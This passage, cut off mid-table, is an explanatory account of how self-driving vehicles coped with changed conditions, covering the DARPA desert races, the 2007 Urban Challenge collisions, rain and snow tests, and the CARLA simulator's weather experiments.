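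Under this arrangement, the car could mistake a dark shadow across the road for a strange surface, but it would only slow down and lose a little time. Missing an obstacle was more serious. A brown object on a brown road matched the road's colour, so the camera gave the car no reason to slow down, and the car might be going too fast to react once the object came within the lidar's range.

### Flat roads and mountain roads

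The team used separate test data from the 2004 course to compare the Gaussian method with an alternative that learned from examples of both drivable and undrivable ground. The table gives the share of drivable terrain that each method recognised. The last row gives the rate at which the methods wrongly reported ground as drivable.

| Distance ahead | Gaussians, flat | Alternative, flat | Gaussians, mountain | Alternative, mountain |
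|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 90.5% | 93.3% | 88.3% | 80.4% |
| 20–35 m | 91.2% | 95.9% | 86.7% | 76.8% |
| 35–50 m | 88.0% | 94.6% | 80.1% | 70.8% |
| Over 50 m | 69.4% | 87.1% | 54.9% | 52.7% |
| Wrongly drivable | 3.7% | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.5% |

The alternative recognised more road than the Gaussians at every distance on flat ground and less at every distance in the mountains, so a test on only one type of road would have wrongly made one method look clearly better. Thrun and colleagues chose the Gaussians because on an open lake bed, where nearly everything is drivable, the car has trouble finding examples of ground it should avoid.

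Both methods did worse in the mountains, even though they kept learning there. Adaptation reduced the effect of changing conditions but did not remove it. Beyond 50 metres on mountain roads, the Gaussian method identified little more than half of the drivable terrain, although a car doesn't need to see as far ahead where it must drive slowly.

### The lidar map that did the teaching

Mistakes in the lidar map could pass into the colour model, and at first the map had many. The software divided the ground into cells and marked a cell as an obstacle if two nearby laser points differed in height by more than a threshold, for example 15 centimetres. Calculating those heights required an accurate estimate of the car's tilt. An error of half a degree makes a point 30 metres away appear about 26 centimetres too high or too low, which is enough for the software to mark flat road as an obstacle. In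 the team's reference data, this simple test marked 12.6% of known drivable ground as obstacles.

These errors had a pattern. Two points from nearly the same moment share almost the same tilt error, so their difference in height is reliable, while points from scans farther apart in time may disagree because the estimate has drifted. Stanley's software therefore treated a height difference as uncertain, with a variance proportional to the time between the scans. It marked an obstacle only if

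p(|Z₁ − Z₂| > δ) > α,

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the two heights, δ is the height threshold and α is the required confidence.

The team set δ, α and the parameters of the drift model by learning from a human driver, an idea borrowed from Pomerleau. A person drove only over clear ground, and the software labelled every cell under the car as drivable. It also labelled a strip on each side of the car as obstacles, at a distance the team set by hand based on the usual road width. A search program then changed one parameter at a time, kept each change that improved the match with the labels, and halved its step size when no change helped.

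On separate test data, the new test and the tuning together cut the share of drivable ground wrongly marked as obstacles from 12.6% to 0.002%. The share of the side strips marked as obstacles barely changed, from 22.6% to 22.0%, so the program had not improved simply by reporting fewer obstacles everywhere. This is strong evidence that Stanley now rarely reported obstacles that weren't there. It is weaker evidence about how many real obstacles Stanley missed, because most of the ground in the strips was flat and harmless.

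Stanley thus used "training" in all three senses. Its lidar parameters came from data recorded before the race, its colour model kept learning during the race, and people chose the road widths, the 25 mph limit and the definition of an obstacle as a difference in height. Stanley could not revise that definition as it drove. Thrun and colleagues acknowledge that the software could not tell tall grass from rocks.

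### What Stanley did in the race

Stanley was the only vehicle to pass all 50 gates in every run of the qualifying event, which was held on the same California speedway as in 2004. It finished the race in 6 hours and 54 minutes, averaging 19.1 mph.

Stanley's team assumed that obstacles on desert roads lie mostly along the sides, so its software kept the car near the middle with a filter that changed slowly. Two parts of the planner addressed problems that had hurt Sandstorm the year before. It had a separate, urgent manoeuvre, a "swerve", for single objects such as rocks and fence posts, and it smoothed the sharp corners out of DARPA's route before the start.

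The software also did not rely on the route file to mark the road exactly. In Beer Bottle Pass, a bank of earth reached well into DARPA's corridor, and Stanley drove an average of 66 centimetres to the right of the centre line. The team suspects that driving on the centre line would have been fatal in many places.

The vision system probably mattered for winning but not for finishing. For 68.2% of the distance, Stanley's speed came from limits computed in advance. Rough or steep ground slowed it for 18.1%, and the camera limited it to 25 mph for 13.1%. Without the camera, Stanley could not have exceeded 25 mph anywhere, and the team calculates that it would have finished in about 7 hours and 5 minutes. That is almost the same as the time of Sandstorm, which finished about 11 minutes after Stanley. The margin is too small to support Dahlkamp and colleagues' claim that the race logs prove Stanley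 could not have won without the camera. Thrun and colleagues say only that it would "possibly" have finished behind Sandstorm.

Stanley also came closer to trouble than its result suggests. Its lidar data stalled 17 times, for 0.3 to 1.1 seconds each time, nearly always between miles 22 and 35. The delayed data received the wrong time stamps, so the software placed obstacles on the map where there were none. The car swerved noticeably four times to avoid them, once on an empty lake bed and once onto the bank beside the road. The team says the bank was drivable and the car was never in danger. That was partly because of where the stalls happened, since a similar swerve in Beer Bottle Pass could have ended the race. The cause was a fault in the flow of data, which an adaptive colour model did not protect against.

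### H1ghlander's engine

H1ghlander started first, five minutes ahead of Stanley, but lost engine power during the race. By mile 73.5 Stanley had come so close that officials paused it to restore the gap, and at mile 101.5 they stopped H1ghlander to let Stanley pass.

The reason remained unknown for 12 years. Robohub's *DARPA challenge mystery solved and how to handle Robocar failures* (2017), which summarises a story in IEEE Spectrum, reports that the cause was probably one of two small electronic controllers for the fuel injectors. Pressing on the controller made the engine lose power or stop, and it may have been damaged when the vehicle rolled over earlier. This was a hardware fault, unrelated to the look of the desert or the software's training.

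Stanley beat a favourite whose engine was failing, which limits what the race can show about learning. The order of finish is weak evidence of whose software coped better with new terrain. Carnegie Mellon had also prepared at length. Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues (2006) report in *A Robust Approach to High-Speed Navigation for Unrehearsed Desert Terrain* that their robots covered more than 3,500 km of desert trails in testing before the race.

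### Why Alice left the course

Alice, a converted Ford van from Caltech, had completed three of its four qualifying runs and driven itself for more than 300 miles in the desert. In the race it hit a concrete barrier after about eight miles. University of Florida's *UF robot car, though not a winner, turns in exciting performance* (2005) describes the van knocking over the barrier, climbing an embankment towards the press area and stopping a few feet short of the fence.

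According to Cremean, two of Alice's medium-range lidars went into an error state about four minutes after the start and did not recover, so the vehicle continued with its long-range and short-range sensors. After half an hour it passed under high-voltage power lines, which disturbed its GPS reception, and the software began to rely on motion sensors whose errors add up over time. When new GPS readings disagreed with the estimated position by about four metres, Alice stopped to correct the estimate and cleared its map of obstacles.

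The correction failed because the GPS receiver was still reporting large errors, so the estimate moved only slowly towards the right value, and after a few seconds the software wrongly treated it as having reached that value. Alice set off with its estimated direction several degrees out, by as much as 8 degrees on one of the thesis's readings. An 8-degree error shifts the calculated position of an object 20 metres ahead sideways by 2.8 metres. The long-range sensors detected the row of barriers, but the software put it in the wrong place on the map, and Alice sped up along what appeared to be open road. The short-range lidar showed the barrier's true position only when Alice was almost touching it. Alice hit the barrier at 6.3 metres per second, or 14 mph.

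Moore, Huang and colleagues give a slightly different account in *Simultaneous Local and Global State Estimation for Robotic Navigation*. They write that the jump in GPS position left obstacles already on the map in the wrong places, and that Alice kept reacting to them. Cremean's account is more credible on this point because it draws on the vehicle's records, which show that Alice had cleared the map. Moore and colleagues blame the storage of obstacles in GPS coordinates. They propose using a local frame instead, a set of coordinates that follows the vehicle's measured motion and does not jump when GPS does. Caltech adopted a similar method for its next vehicle.

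The problem was a change in the state of Alice's sensors, not the terrain. Alice had practised on the 2004 course, as Stanley had, and on harder ground than the flat stretch where it crashed. The team had partly foreseen the sensor problem, and its specification called for the vehicle to keep working with up to two failed sensors. Alice lost two, but its software did not reduce its speed to allow for the gap in its view or the uncertainty about its position.

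Alice's vulnerability to GPS problems had already appeared at the qualifying event. In its first run, a tunnel blocked GPS, the position estimate drifted, and the vehicle reversed out of the corridor. The team then let Alice correct its estimate whenever it stood still, and it finished the remaining three runs. This fix required GPS to be reliable again by the time the vehicle stopped, which was true outside the tunnel in the test but not near the power lines.

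### Learning from the feel of the ground

DARPA returned to fast off-road driving in the 2020s with a programme called RACER (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency), which aims to develop driverless vehicles that cross rough country about as fast as a human driver could. Stanley's test of flatness is unreliable away from roads, because harmless tall grass can fail it and deep mud can pass it. Researchers have therefore looked for other ways for a vehicle to label its own data, such as recording how much it shakes or slips on a piece of ground and linking that to how the ground looked from a distance. Neural networks already trained on large collections of images can describe the ground's appearance in more detail than Stanley's three colour values. But this method labels only ground the vehicle has driven over, and the vehicle cannot safely collect examples of a cliff edge.

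## The 2007 Urban Challenge: traffic added, most of city driving left out

In the desert races, DARPA paused one vehicle when another needed to pass, so the software did not have to deal with moving traffic. In DARPA's third competition, the Urban Challenge of 3 November 2007, 11 driverless vehicles shared the streets of a former air force base in Victorville, California, with 30 cars driven by professionals. The streets were closed to everyone else. Six of the 11 driverless vehicles finished.

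DARPA (2006) had announced the event as a simulated military supply mission of 60 miles through a mock urban area, with a six-hour time limit and a first prize of $2 million. Of the 89 teams that applied, 35 reached the eight-day qualifying event at the same base. Carnegie Mellon's Boss won, and Junior, the successor to Stanford's Stanley, came second. DARPA's accounts differ on which car crossed the line first: its archived page puts Junior ahead by a minute, while its present page puts Boss ahead by 19 minutes. The finishing order did not decide the result, because the judges combined driving time with penalties for breaking California's traffic rules.

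### What the event tested and what it left out

The qualifying event had three courses. In Area A, vehicles merged into and out of two-way traffic on a tight loop. Area B tested lane keeping over 2.8 miles. It included a stretch of parked cars and obstacles, nicknamed the Gauntlet, and ended with parking in a space between two cars. Area C had four-way stops, where vehicles had to work out whose turn it was, and roadblocks that forced them to turn round and find another route.

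*Small summary of what DARPA's Urban Challenge entails* (2007), a blog post, lists DARPA's evaluation criteria for basic navigation and traffic, including stop lines, speed limits, U-turns, following distance, queueing and precedence at intersections. Cornell's team defined its vehicle's surroundings as parked and moving cars, other fixed obstacles, and the road. The course had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights.

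The race also included no night driving or bad weather. It began at sunrise and lasted about six hours, in fine weather with good visibility. Traffic was present but controlled, and the other robots were the least predictable part of it. The human drivers were professionals in cars with safety cages, a DARPA chase vehicle with a radio stop switch followed each robot, and officials could halt the whole course at once.

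DARPA also gave the teams a map file, no more than two days before the race, with the positions of roads, lanes, stop lines and parking spaces. It gave them the order of the checkpoints five minutes before each launch, so the vehicles had to choose their own routes through a road network the teams already knew.

### How the teams prepared

*Tartan Racing* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2007) reports that Boss's builders ran standardised tests of single components and of the whole vehicle, and used the results to decide what to change next. Cornell's team drew lanes and directions of travel by hand onto its map of the parking areas so that its vehicle could treat those areas as roads, but this kind of work helps only on the course that has been mapped.

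MIT practised at El Toro, a Marine Corps base in southern California. A team led by Ford joined it there for about a week with XAV-250, a converted pickup truck. *A Perspective on Emerging Automotive Safety Applications* (McBride, Ivan and colleagues, 2008) reports that the truck at first drove about 1.5 metres to one side, roughly half a lane. MIT's map and the truck's positioning unit used different coordinate systems, which disagree by that distance in southern California. The Ford engineers recognised the problem at once because they had watched strong teams make the same mistake in the desert races.

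An earlier problem came from the reflective roadworks tape that the Ford-led team used to mark lanes on a test course for a DARPA inspection visit. The team's lidar measured distance by the moment at which the returning light was brightest. The tape was so bright that it saturated the detector as soon as the edge of the beam touched it, so the measured distance was too short at first and then too long as the beam left the tape. The error could exceed half a metre, and the software marked the lane lines as obstacles. For the demonstration, the team raised the height at which the lidar software counted something as an obstacle from 25 centimetres to one metre. This removed the false positives, but it also made the software ignore real obstacles lower than a metre.

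### The collision between Talos and Skynet

About four and a half hours into the race, MIT's Land Rover, Talos, and Cornell's Chevrolet Tahoe, Skynet, collided at walking pace while both were turning at a junction onto a one-way road. Neither suffered more than scrapes, and both finished. The two teams compared their logs in a joint paper, *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008).

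Skynet reached the junction first and got stuck in the turn. Its software worked out the lane by joining DARPA's waypoints with straight segments, which cut off part of the real lane on a sharp bend. Concrete barriers took up much of what remained, and the planner could not normally use a path outside the lane. Small variations in the laser data therefore made the way ahead appear blocked, and Skynet braked several times. Then the software assigned some sensor readings to the wrong object and created an obstacle that did not exist. The software deleted it after about two seconds, but Skynet had already started its routine for blocked roads. It reversed about a vehicle length, tried again while ignoring small obstacles, and then dropped the lane boundaries from its plan. It still found no path, and waited.

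Talos had stopped behind Skynet's chase vehicle and should have queued there. A software bug made Talos treat the lane as 3 metres wider on the left than it was. Talos drove past the chase vehicle as it would have passed a parked car, stopped at the line, detected nothing coming from the left, and entered the junction.

Talos's lidar had detected Skynet, but its software did not identify objects as vehicles. It divided them into static and moving ones, and counted an object as moving only above 3 metres per second, or about 7 mph. Skynet was standing still and later moved at half that speed, so Talos treated it as a static obstacle and did not predict where it would go. Talos also did not keep the distance it normally kept from a car in a queue, because MIT's engineers had assumed that static objects inside junctions would be things like signposts, traffic islands and overhanging trees. Talos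 planned to pass between Skynet and the left edge of the lane and then turn right to line up with the new road, which would have worked if Skynet had stayed where it was.

While Talos was passing, another small variation in the laser data made Skynet's path appear clear, and Skynet drove forward. Its planner ignored Talos because Talos was outside the lane as Skynet's software had drawn it and was not blocking the planned path. The lidars on Skynet's sides could not measure Talos's speed. Skynet began to track Talos as a moving object only one second before contact. Half a second later, Talos was too close to sense properly, and the software treated its speed and direction as constant.

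Talos ran out of safe paths 0.55 seconds before contact. Its emergency routine braked as hard as possible and kept the steering from the last workable path, which turned right, towards Skynet. Fletcher and colleagues argue that the routine should have been allowed to cross the lane boundary, since a collision is worse than leaving the lane.

The widened lane was an ordinary bug, unrelated to changed conditions. Fletcher and colleagues attributed it to incomplete testing, and without it Talos would have waited its turn. But both vehicles were also still tuned for the qualifying event. Their teams had set them to enter a new lane quickly, which was right in Area A, where slow merging left a vehicle exposed to oncoming traffic. That tuning did not suit a one-way road, which had no oncoming traffic, and both vehicles still converged on the same narrow entry.

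MIT chose Talos's speed threshold as a deliberate compromise. When a vehicle moves past a gap, the part of a wall visible through it shifts and can look like a car driving the other way. A lower threshold would have produced more of these false detections. But with the threshold MIT chose, the software predicted that a car moving at just under 3 metres per second would stay still, although it would cover almost 6 metres in two seconds. An earlier version had tried to recognise vehicles by their size and position. In one test it briefly lost track of a waiting car, registered it as a new arrival when it reappeared, and sent Talos through the junction out of turn. MIT removed that weakness by giving up vehicle recognition, but the software could then no longer treat a stopped car differently from a post.

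Human drivers make that distinction without effort. Earlier in the race, a DARPA chase driver found Skynet stopped in the wrong lane. Not knowing what it would do next, he drove over the kerb to get round it, although there was enough room on the road.

### A slow car that Talos took for a fixed obstacle

The same weakness had caused a collision an hour and a half earlier. In one of the course's open areas, a German entry called Caroline drove slowly towards Talos. Talos treated it as a static obstacle and kept adjusting its path to get round the left side, until no path was left and the two touched. Officials retired Caroline soon afterwards.

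The Gauntlet could not have exposed this problem. Talos had driven past rows of parked cars there that looked much like Caroline and Skynet to its sensors, but none of them moved.

Fletcher and colleagues list seven collisions and close calls between robots during the race. In four of them, Talos treated a stopped or creeping vehicle as one that would stay out of its way. The list may overstate Talos's share because the team compiled it from the webcast and vehicle logs, and MIT's own logs were the easiest to search. Even so, four cases in one day suggest a gap in the design more than a freak event.

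### The false kerb that stopped Ford's truck

XAV-250 stopped at a stop sign and did not move on, because its lidar software misidentified either a rain gutter or the raised middle of the road ahead as a kerb across its path. DARPA eventually disqualified the truck for excessive delay.

The truck was running MIT's software, which the Ford-led team had adopted in August after falling behind with its own. MIT's method found kerbs by comparing the height of neighbouring patches of ground, and MIT had developed it for coarser sensors. The truck's road-scanning lidars took a reading every 0.02 degrees, compared with every degree on MIT's Talos, and its main rotating lidar was also finer. McBride and colleagues suspect that the denser data contained more small differences in height and so produced more false kerbs.

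The team had seen this failure before, when a false kerb stopped the truck at a similar junction in Area B. The engineers then replayed all their recordings, adjusted the settings until no false kerbs appeared, and stopped using the road-scanning lidars for kerb detection. The recordings had become a training set, and eliminating false kerbs in them did not prevent another in the race.

A false kerb should have delayed the truck for only about 90 seconds. After that long without progress, the software was meant to relax its rule against crossing kerbs. But in Area C the truck had tried to get past a roadblock by driving between the barrels and a tree in a neighbouring yard. While the engineers looked for a remedy, they increased the waiting time tenfold, to about 15 minutes, and forgot to change it back. When they collected the truck, its planner already had a valid path but could not use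 it until the timer ran out.

McBride and colleagues concluded that only realistic surroundings reveal a system's weaknesses, and that no number of laps in a car park can replace a few blocks of real streets. They had tested at more than half a dozen sites, but found one of their most serious bugs, the response to a roadblock with no legal way round it, only in Area C. The practice areas had no similar layout to test a fix on. They wanted DARPA to provide a common test site for all teams because they had learned a great deal from driving beside MIT's vehicle.

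They also complain that the qualifying events never represented the finals well. Their experience only partly supports this. Area B gave them a clear warning of the fault that later stopped the truck, and they describe that area as very similar to the final course apart from its many stalled cars. They lacked the time to find the cause, and they had no check that the settings they had changed for one test were right for the next.

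### Feasible, but where?

DARPA took the six finishers as proof that autonomous urban driving "could become a reality", and the evidence for this is good. Vehicles with very different software drove for hours among other cars, waited their turn at junctions, parked, and found new routes. Three years earlier, no vehicle had managed eight miles of empty desert trail. In eight days of qualifying, the robots hit only one of the traffic cars.

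The race also provides a rough measure of reliability. Like the earlier estimates for the desert races, McBride and colleagues' calculation assumes that failures are equally likely on every mile, but it derives the failure rate from the share of vehicles that finished. This gives −ln(5/23) / 132 = 0.012 failures per mile for the 2005 desert race and −ln(6/11) / 60 = 0.010 for the Urban Challenge, or about one every 100 miles. At the Urban Challenge rate, a car driven the American average of 15,000 miles a year would fail about 150 times a year. The true rate was probably somewhat higher, because a few finishers had human help along the way.

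American drivers at the time averaged 1.1 million miles per injury and 69 million per death. McBride and colleagues conclude that robots were about four orders of magnitude worse than people at avoiding minor accidents and perhaps six at avoiding fatal ones. That comparison is too harsh because it counts harmless events, such as a truck waiting at a stop sign, against the robots. A fair comparison was impossible because the six finishers drove about 360 miles in total, far too few to estimate how often such vehicles would hurt people.

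The course had no children stepping off the pavement, red lights or wet nights, so more miles on it would not have shown how the vehicles would handle them. *Toward Robotic Cars*, a later article by Sebastian Thrun, who led Stanford's team, calls both competitions "far simpler than everyday driving" and the vehicles still far too unreliable for practical use. Thrun adds that no DARPA race dealt with the slow changes that make a map wrong, such as new roads, moved lanes and construction zones. Area C included blocked roads, but a barrier across a street is easier to interpret than a street whose lanes have moved.

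Thrun's judgement is more persuasive because he had reason to praise the event: his cars had come first in one race and second in the other. The Urban Challenge showed that software could handle orderly traffic on a mapped, closed course in daylight and good weather. Even there, the vehicles had trouble with a car that stopped and started unpredictably, as cars on busy streets do every day.

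## The same car in different weather: the 2014 Hyundai contest and a Canadian car in snow

The Urban Challenge took place in fine weather, so it did not test its vehicles on wet roads. Hyundai's Future Automobile Technology Competition, held in South Korea in 2014, happened to test the same vehicles in both dry and wet conditions. Twelve teams entered, and four reached the final round. The first day was sunny and dry, but rain soaked the course on the second.

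Hyundai had run such contests since 2009. Lee, Yoon and colleagues write in *KAIST EureCar* that the first required cars to follow a route around fixed and fairly simple obstacles. The second added moving obstacles, traffic lights and pedestrians, so the cars depended more on perception.

### A dry run and a wet run

The best-known pair of runs came from a car built at KAIST, a South Korean technical university. Jalopnik's *This Is How Bad Self-Driving Cars Suck In The Rain* shows videos of the car on a dry day and a wet day, and says that the car, its equipment and software were the same on both. On the wet day the team had to press the emergency stop at least twice. The car veered to the side of the road, failed to detect a kerb, nearly struck a light pole and hit a barrier while parking. But it had also hit barricades on the dry day.

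This is a natural experiment, a comparison that nobody planned. Sandstorm's software, terrain and course length all changed between the speedway and the desert in 2004. Here the same vehicle ran the same software on both days, so differences between teams or designs cannot explain why it did worse.

The evidence is still thin, consisting of videos and short press reports without vehicle logs like those used to explain the collision between Talos and Skynet. Chance could also have produced the contrast. Suppose weather made no difference and every run had an even chance of going badly. A given car would then have a good dry run followed by a bad wet one a quarter of the time, and the chance that at least one of four finalists did so would be 1 − (3/4)⁴, or 68%. Reporters naturally pick the most striking pair of runs. The case for blaming the rain therefore depends mostly on whether the car's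 errors are the kind that water would cause.

Several conditions changed at once. Jalopnik mentions the wet surface, the direction of the sun and the shifting angle of the car. It also says the second run came just after the rain, so water on the road probably mattered more than drops in the air.

### What water does to a camera, a laser and a tyre

Dry asphalt is rough and scatters light in every direction, so a white line looks brighter than the road around it from any angle. A film of water fills the pits in the surface and acts as a mirror at shallow angles. A camera two metres above the ground views a point on the road 20 metres ahead at an angle of about 6 degrees to the surface. A smooth film of water reflects only about 2% of the light that falls straight down on it, but more than half of the light that strikes it at 6 degrees. The camera therefore records a reflection of the sky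 on top of both the paint and the asphalt.

One measure of how well the line stands out is its contrast,

C = (L_line − L_road) / (L_line + L_road),

where L is brightness. Take a line with a brightness of 50 on asphalt with a brightness of 10, which gives a contrast of 40/60 = 0.67. If the reflected sky adds 100 to both, the contrast falls to 40/260 = 0.15. A lane detector with a threshold of 0.3, tuned on a dry day, would find the line in the first case and miss it in the second. If the film reflects the sun itself, both parts of the image may reach the camera's maximum brightness and the line disappears. But the effect depends on direction. Where the camera faces a dark part of the surroundings, wet asphalt simply looks darker and the line may be easier to see than on a dry day.

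Torc, a developer of self-driving vehicles, reports that wet roads remain difficult even in sunshine, because the reflective surface distorts the view of lane lines. A car can also follow the wrong line, as a writer for Digital Trends found in a 2015 Honda CR-V with steering assistance. On a dark, rain-soaked motorway, the car locked onto a faded old marking and tried to steer across the flow of traffic.

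Lidar supplies its own light, so the position of the sun matters much less, but water affects the laser beam too. Anand, Lohani and colleagues (2026), in *ReaLiTy and LADS*, model the strength of the returning signal as

I = (ρ cos θ / R) · e^(−2αR).

Here ρ is the reflectance of the surface, θ is the angle between the beam and a line perpendicular to the surface, R is the distance, and α is the rate at which rain or snow weakens the beam. The factor of 2 is there because the light travels out and back. (The usual textbook formula divides by R² instead of R, which does not change the weather term.)

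For the same point 20 metres ahead, cos θ is only about 0.1, so even dry asphalt returns about a tenth of the light that a wall of the same material facing the sensor would return at that distance. When the road is wet, the water reflects much of the beam forward, and the road surface may vanish from the data. If the reflected beam hits another car and comes back along the same path, the lidar measures too long a distance, and the software places a false point below the road.

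The University of Minnesota's *The Future of Mobility* explains that falling drops also reflect some of the laser's light straight back, which produces points in empty air. The rest of the beam weakens with distance. With an illustrative α of 0.005 per metre, the weather term leaves 82% of the signal at 20 metres and 37% at 100 metres, so distant objects disappear first. The drops affect radar much less because its waves are thousands of times longer than the laser's.

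Water also reduces grip. A car going round a bend of radius r at speed v needs a sideways acceleration of v²/r, and the tyres can supply at most μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is gravity. The tightest bend it can take therefore has a radius of v²/μg. At 30 km/h that is about 9 metres on dry asphalt, where μ is typically 0.8, 14 metres on a wet road with a μ of 0.5, and 35 metres on packed snow with a μ of 0.2. If a controller tuned on dry asphalt commands a tighter turn than the surface allows, the car runs wide even though perception and planning were right. Changing Lanes' *Automated Driving in Winter Conditions* adds that slippery roads leave less time for a correction.

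### What probably went wrong with the KAIST car

Despite its headline, HuffPost UK's *Self Driving Cars In The Rain Turn Into Sliding Death Traps* reports that the teams blamed visibility more than control of the car. The errors in the video support this explanation. A skidding car may miss a bend, but a skid does not explain why software failed to detect a kerb. Grip also matters little at parking speed. From 5 km/h, a car needs about 20 centimetres to stop on a wet surface (μ = 0.5) and 12 centimetres on a dry one (μ = 0.8). The collision with the barrier is weak evidence about the effect of rain, since the car had also hit barricades in the dry.

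In KAIST's software, a missed detection could lead directly to a driving error. Lee, Oh and colleagues, in *EureCar, KAIST Self-Driving car*, explain that their cars follow a path planned in advance and keep one local map of obstacles. The map includes real objects and imaginary obstacles that the software adds to make the car obey a rule, such as a barrier across the lane at a red light. The planner changes the path only where the path crosses an obstacle on the map. If glare hides a pedestrian or a traffic sign from the detector, no obstacle appears and the car drives on. A false detection can block a clear road.

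The group had two cars by 2014, and the press reports do not identify which one is in the videos. The older EureCar had seven laser scanners, four cameras and a high-precision positioning system. EureCar Turbo, which the students completed in six months by reusing software, had a single rotating lidar, five cameras and cheap GPS receivers. A car with less accurate positioning relies more on its own sensors to find the lane, so losing sight of the markings would have been a bigger problem for the Turbo.

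Lee and colleagues describe a hand-designed planner and controller but don't say whether any detector was trained on data. The contest is therefore better evidence about tuning and design assumptions than about training sets.

### Reading lane paint with a laser

The KAIST group then worked on the problem directly. In *EureCar turbo* (2016), Lee, Jung and colleagues presented the car as able to handle adverse weather, and a journal article followed, *Development of a self-driving car that can handle the adverse weather* (2018). Its method uses the strength of the returning light, which lidar records along with the distance to each point. Road paint is made highly reflective so that drivers can see it at night, and it returns a laser beam more strongly than asphalt does. The software can therefore find lane markings in the lidar data when shadows or rain have changed the lighting, and combine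 them with what the cameras detect.

The approach makes sense because the two sensors fail for partly different reasons. A reflection of the evening sun can blind the camera without hiding the paint from the laser. But the errors are not fully independent, because water over the paint weakens the light that the paint reflects back towards its source, which is also why drivers struggle to see wet lines at night. The group applied the method to EureCar to see whether it could run in real time, which is an easier test than repeating the dry and wet runs of 2014 with and without the new software.

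Waymo (2016), which grew out of Google's self-driving project, described a different response. Its cars estimated how hard it was raining, drove more cautiously on wet roads, and pulled over to wait when a storm was too severe. They also used radar to see through the clutter that rain causes.

### The Waterloo car and its winter recordings

Snow combines these problems and adds others. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Self-Driving Cars Can Handle Neither Rain nor Sleet nor Snow* reports that snow and seagulls were two of the biggest obstacles for NuTonomy, which was testing cars in Boston. Ross McKenzie, who managed the automotive research centre at the University of Waterloo in Ontario, recalled in Insurance Journal's *Driving in Snow* (2018) that a patch of ice once registered as a pothole on a vehicle's lidar. A mirror-like surface can cause this error because the beam either doesn't return or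 produces a point below the road.

Waterloo developed its own test car, the Autonomoose, with the University of Toronto. It was a modified Lincoln MKZ with eight cameras and a 32-beam lidar, and its software had driven it more than 100 km on public roads by the time the two universities published their winter recordings. Pitropov, Garcia and colleagues (2020) explain in *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* that they made the recordings to fill a gap in existing data. KITTI, a widely used German driving dataset, contains only clear weather. Several newer datasets included rain or cloud, but in December 2019 none combined snow with lidar data, camera images and labelled objects, so a team could train and test a detector on the standard data without any snow.

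The Canadian dataset covers 75 drives over about 20 km, recorded on three days in March 2018 and February 2019. The labelled part has 7,000 lidar scans and 56,000 images. The researchers graded snowfall by counting the isolated laser points that a filter removed from a box of air around the car. A snowflake usually produces one point with few neighbours, unlike the dense group produced by a wall or another car. They classed a drive as light snow if the filter removed 25 to 249 points, medium from 250, heavy from 500, and extreme from 750 to 1,500.

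The grade describes snow in the air but not on the ground, so the researchers recorded road cover separately. Snow covered the road in 57 of the 75 drives. The dataset covers only three days in one region, so it cannot represent winter in general. Cars appear in its labels 281,941 times and bicycles with riders only 265 times, so the dataset is of little use for measuring how well a detector finds cyclists in snow.

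Krzysztof Czarnecki, one of the dataset's creators, warned in the University of Waterloo's *Teaching self-driving cars how to handle the worst of winter* that a car could miss a vehicle or a pedestrian because winter weather changes how the scene looks.

### Snow changes shapes

Darkness and a white landscape affect lidar less than cameras, but snow changes the shapes that lidar measures. It buries kerbs, narrows lanes with ploughed banks, raises the road surface, and turns a parked car into a larger, rounder object. Software that finds the road edge by looking for a step 10 centimetres high will find no step under a smooth drift, or will find one at the edge of a snowbank a metre inside the real kerb.

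Falling snow adds false points to lidar data. A filter can remove them before detection, but it can also mislabel real points as snow. *LIORNet* (2026), a learned snow filter, includes a step to correct these errors, using the height of the lidar and the distance at which a snowflake could plausibly return a signal. No such filter can restore a kerb that lies under the snow.

Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, tested five lidar detectors on two sets of winter recordings and found that they detected cars better as snowfall increased, despite the changed shapes. For the recordings from Michigan's Upper Peninsula, the researchers used detectors trained only on clear-weather KITTI data. The other set was the Canadian dataset, whose lidar has half as many beams as KITTI's, so they first retrained the detectors on half of its recordings, with the snow points filtered out, and then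 tested them on the other half, unfiltered.

To find the reason, Yang and Bos removed the falling snow from the test data. This improved average precision, a score that combines missed cars with false reports, by 6.72% on average in the Michigan data, but made almost no difference in the Canadian data. Falling snow therefore lowered scores in the heavier storms, yet after filtering, scores in both datasets still rose as snowfall increased.

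The number of laser points on each car explained most of the pattern, because detectors find a car more easily when more points fall on it. That number rose with snowfall, with a correlation of 0.82 in Michigan and 0.73 in Canada. The cars in the Michigan data were not significantly closer in heavy snow, so distance does not explain the increase. Yang and Bos think snow lying on the cars adds points by making them bigger and by covering glossy paint, which reflects a slanting beam away, with a rough white surface that sends some of it back. Water has the opposite effect on asphalt. Their separate comparison of clean and snow-covered vehicles supports both mechanisms, though flakes close to a car may also have added points.

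The result covers only cars. A pedestrian does not collect a thick layer of snow, and Yang and Bos have not yet tested whether smaller objects benefit at all. The result also depends on snow in the air and snow on the cars increasing together. In the first minutes of a storm, heavy snow falls around clean cars, so a detector gets the added noise without the extra points. The reverse is true on a clear morning after the storm. If a test records only "heavy snow", researchers cannot tell whether the detector improved or the cars it has to find changed.

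## Controlled experiments: models trained in clear weather and tested in fog, rain, snow and darkness

Several conditions changed between the dry and wet days of Hyundai's contest, and nobody could repeat the dry run with only the water added. In a controlled experiment, researchers change one condition while keeping the model and scenes the same, so any difference in score comes from that condition or from chance.

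Real experiments only approximate a comparison in which nothing but the weather changes. A simulator can redraw the same street in rain, but its images look artificial. Photographs are realistic, but sets taken on foggy and sunny days usually differ in more than the fog. Researchers can also use an image generator to change the weather in real photographs, although it may alter other details too.

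### Two towns and six kinds of weather

CARLA, a free driving simulator, made such tests popular. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), in *CARLA*, trained three kinds of driver in a simulated town with 2.9 km of road, in four kinds of weather: clear day, clear sunset, daytime rain, and daytime just after rain. They then tested the drivers in a second town and in two new kinds of weather, a cloudy day and soft rain at sunset. The drivers were:

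- a modular pipeline, in which a trained network labelled each pixel as road, lane marking, moving object and so on, and hand-written rules chose the path;
- an imitation learner, a single network that learned from about 14 hours of human driving, much as ALVINN had;
- a reinforcement learner, a network that learned by trial and error, with rewards for progress and penalties for collisions, over the equivalent of 12 days of driving.

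In the hardest task, the car had to drive among other cars and pedestrians and reach a destination within a time limit. The table gives the percentage of successful trips.

| Driver | Training town and weather | New weather | New town | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular pipeline | 77 | 89 | 24 | 44 |
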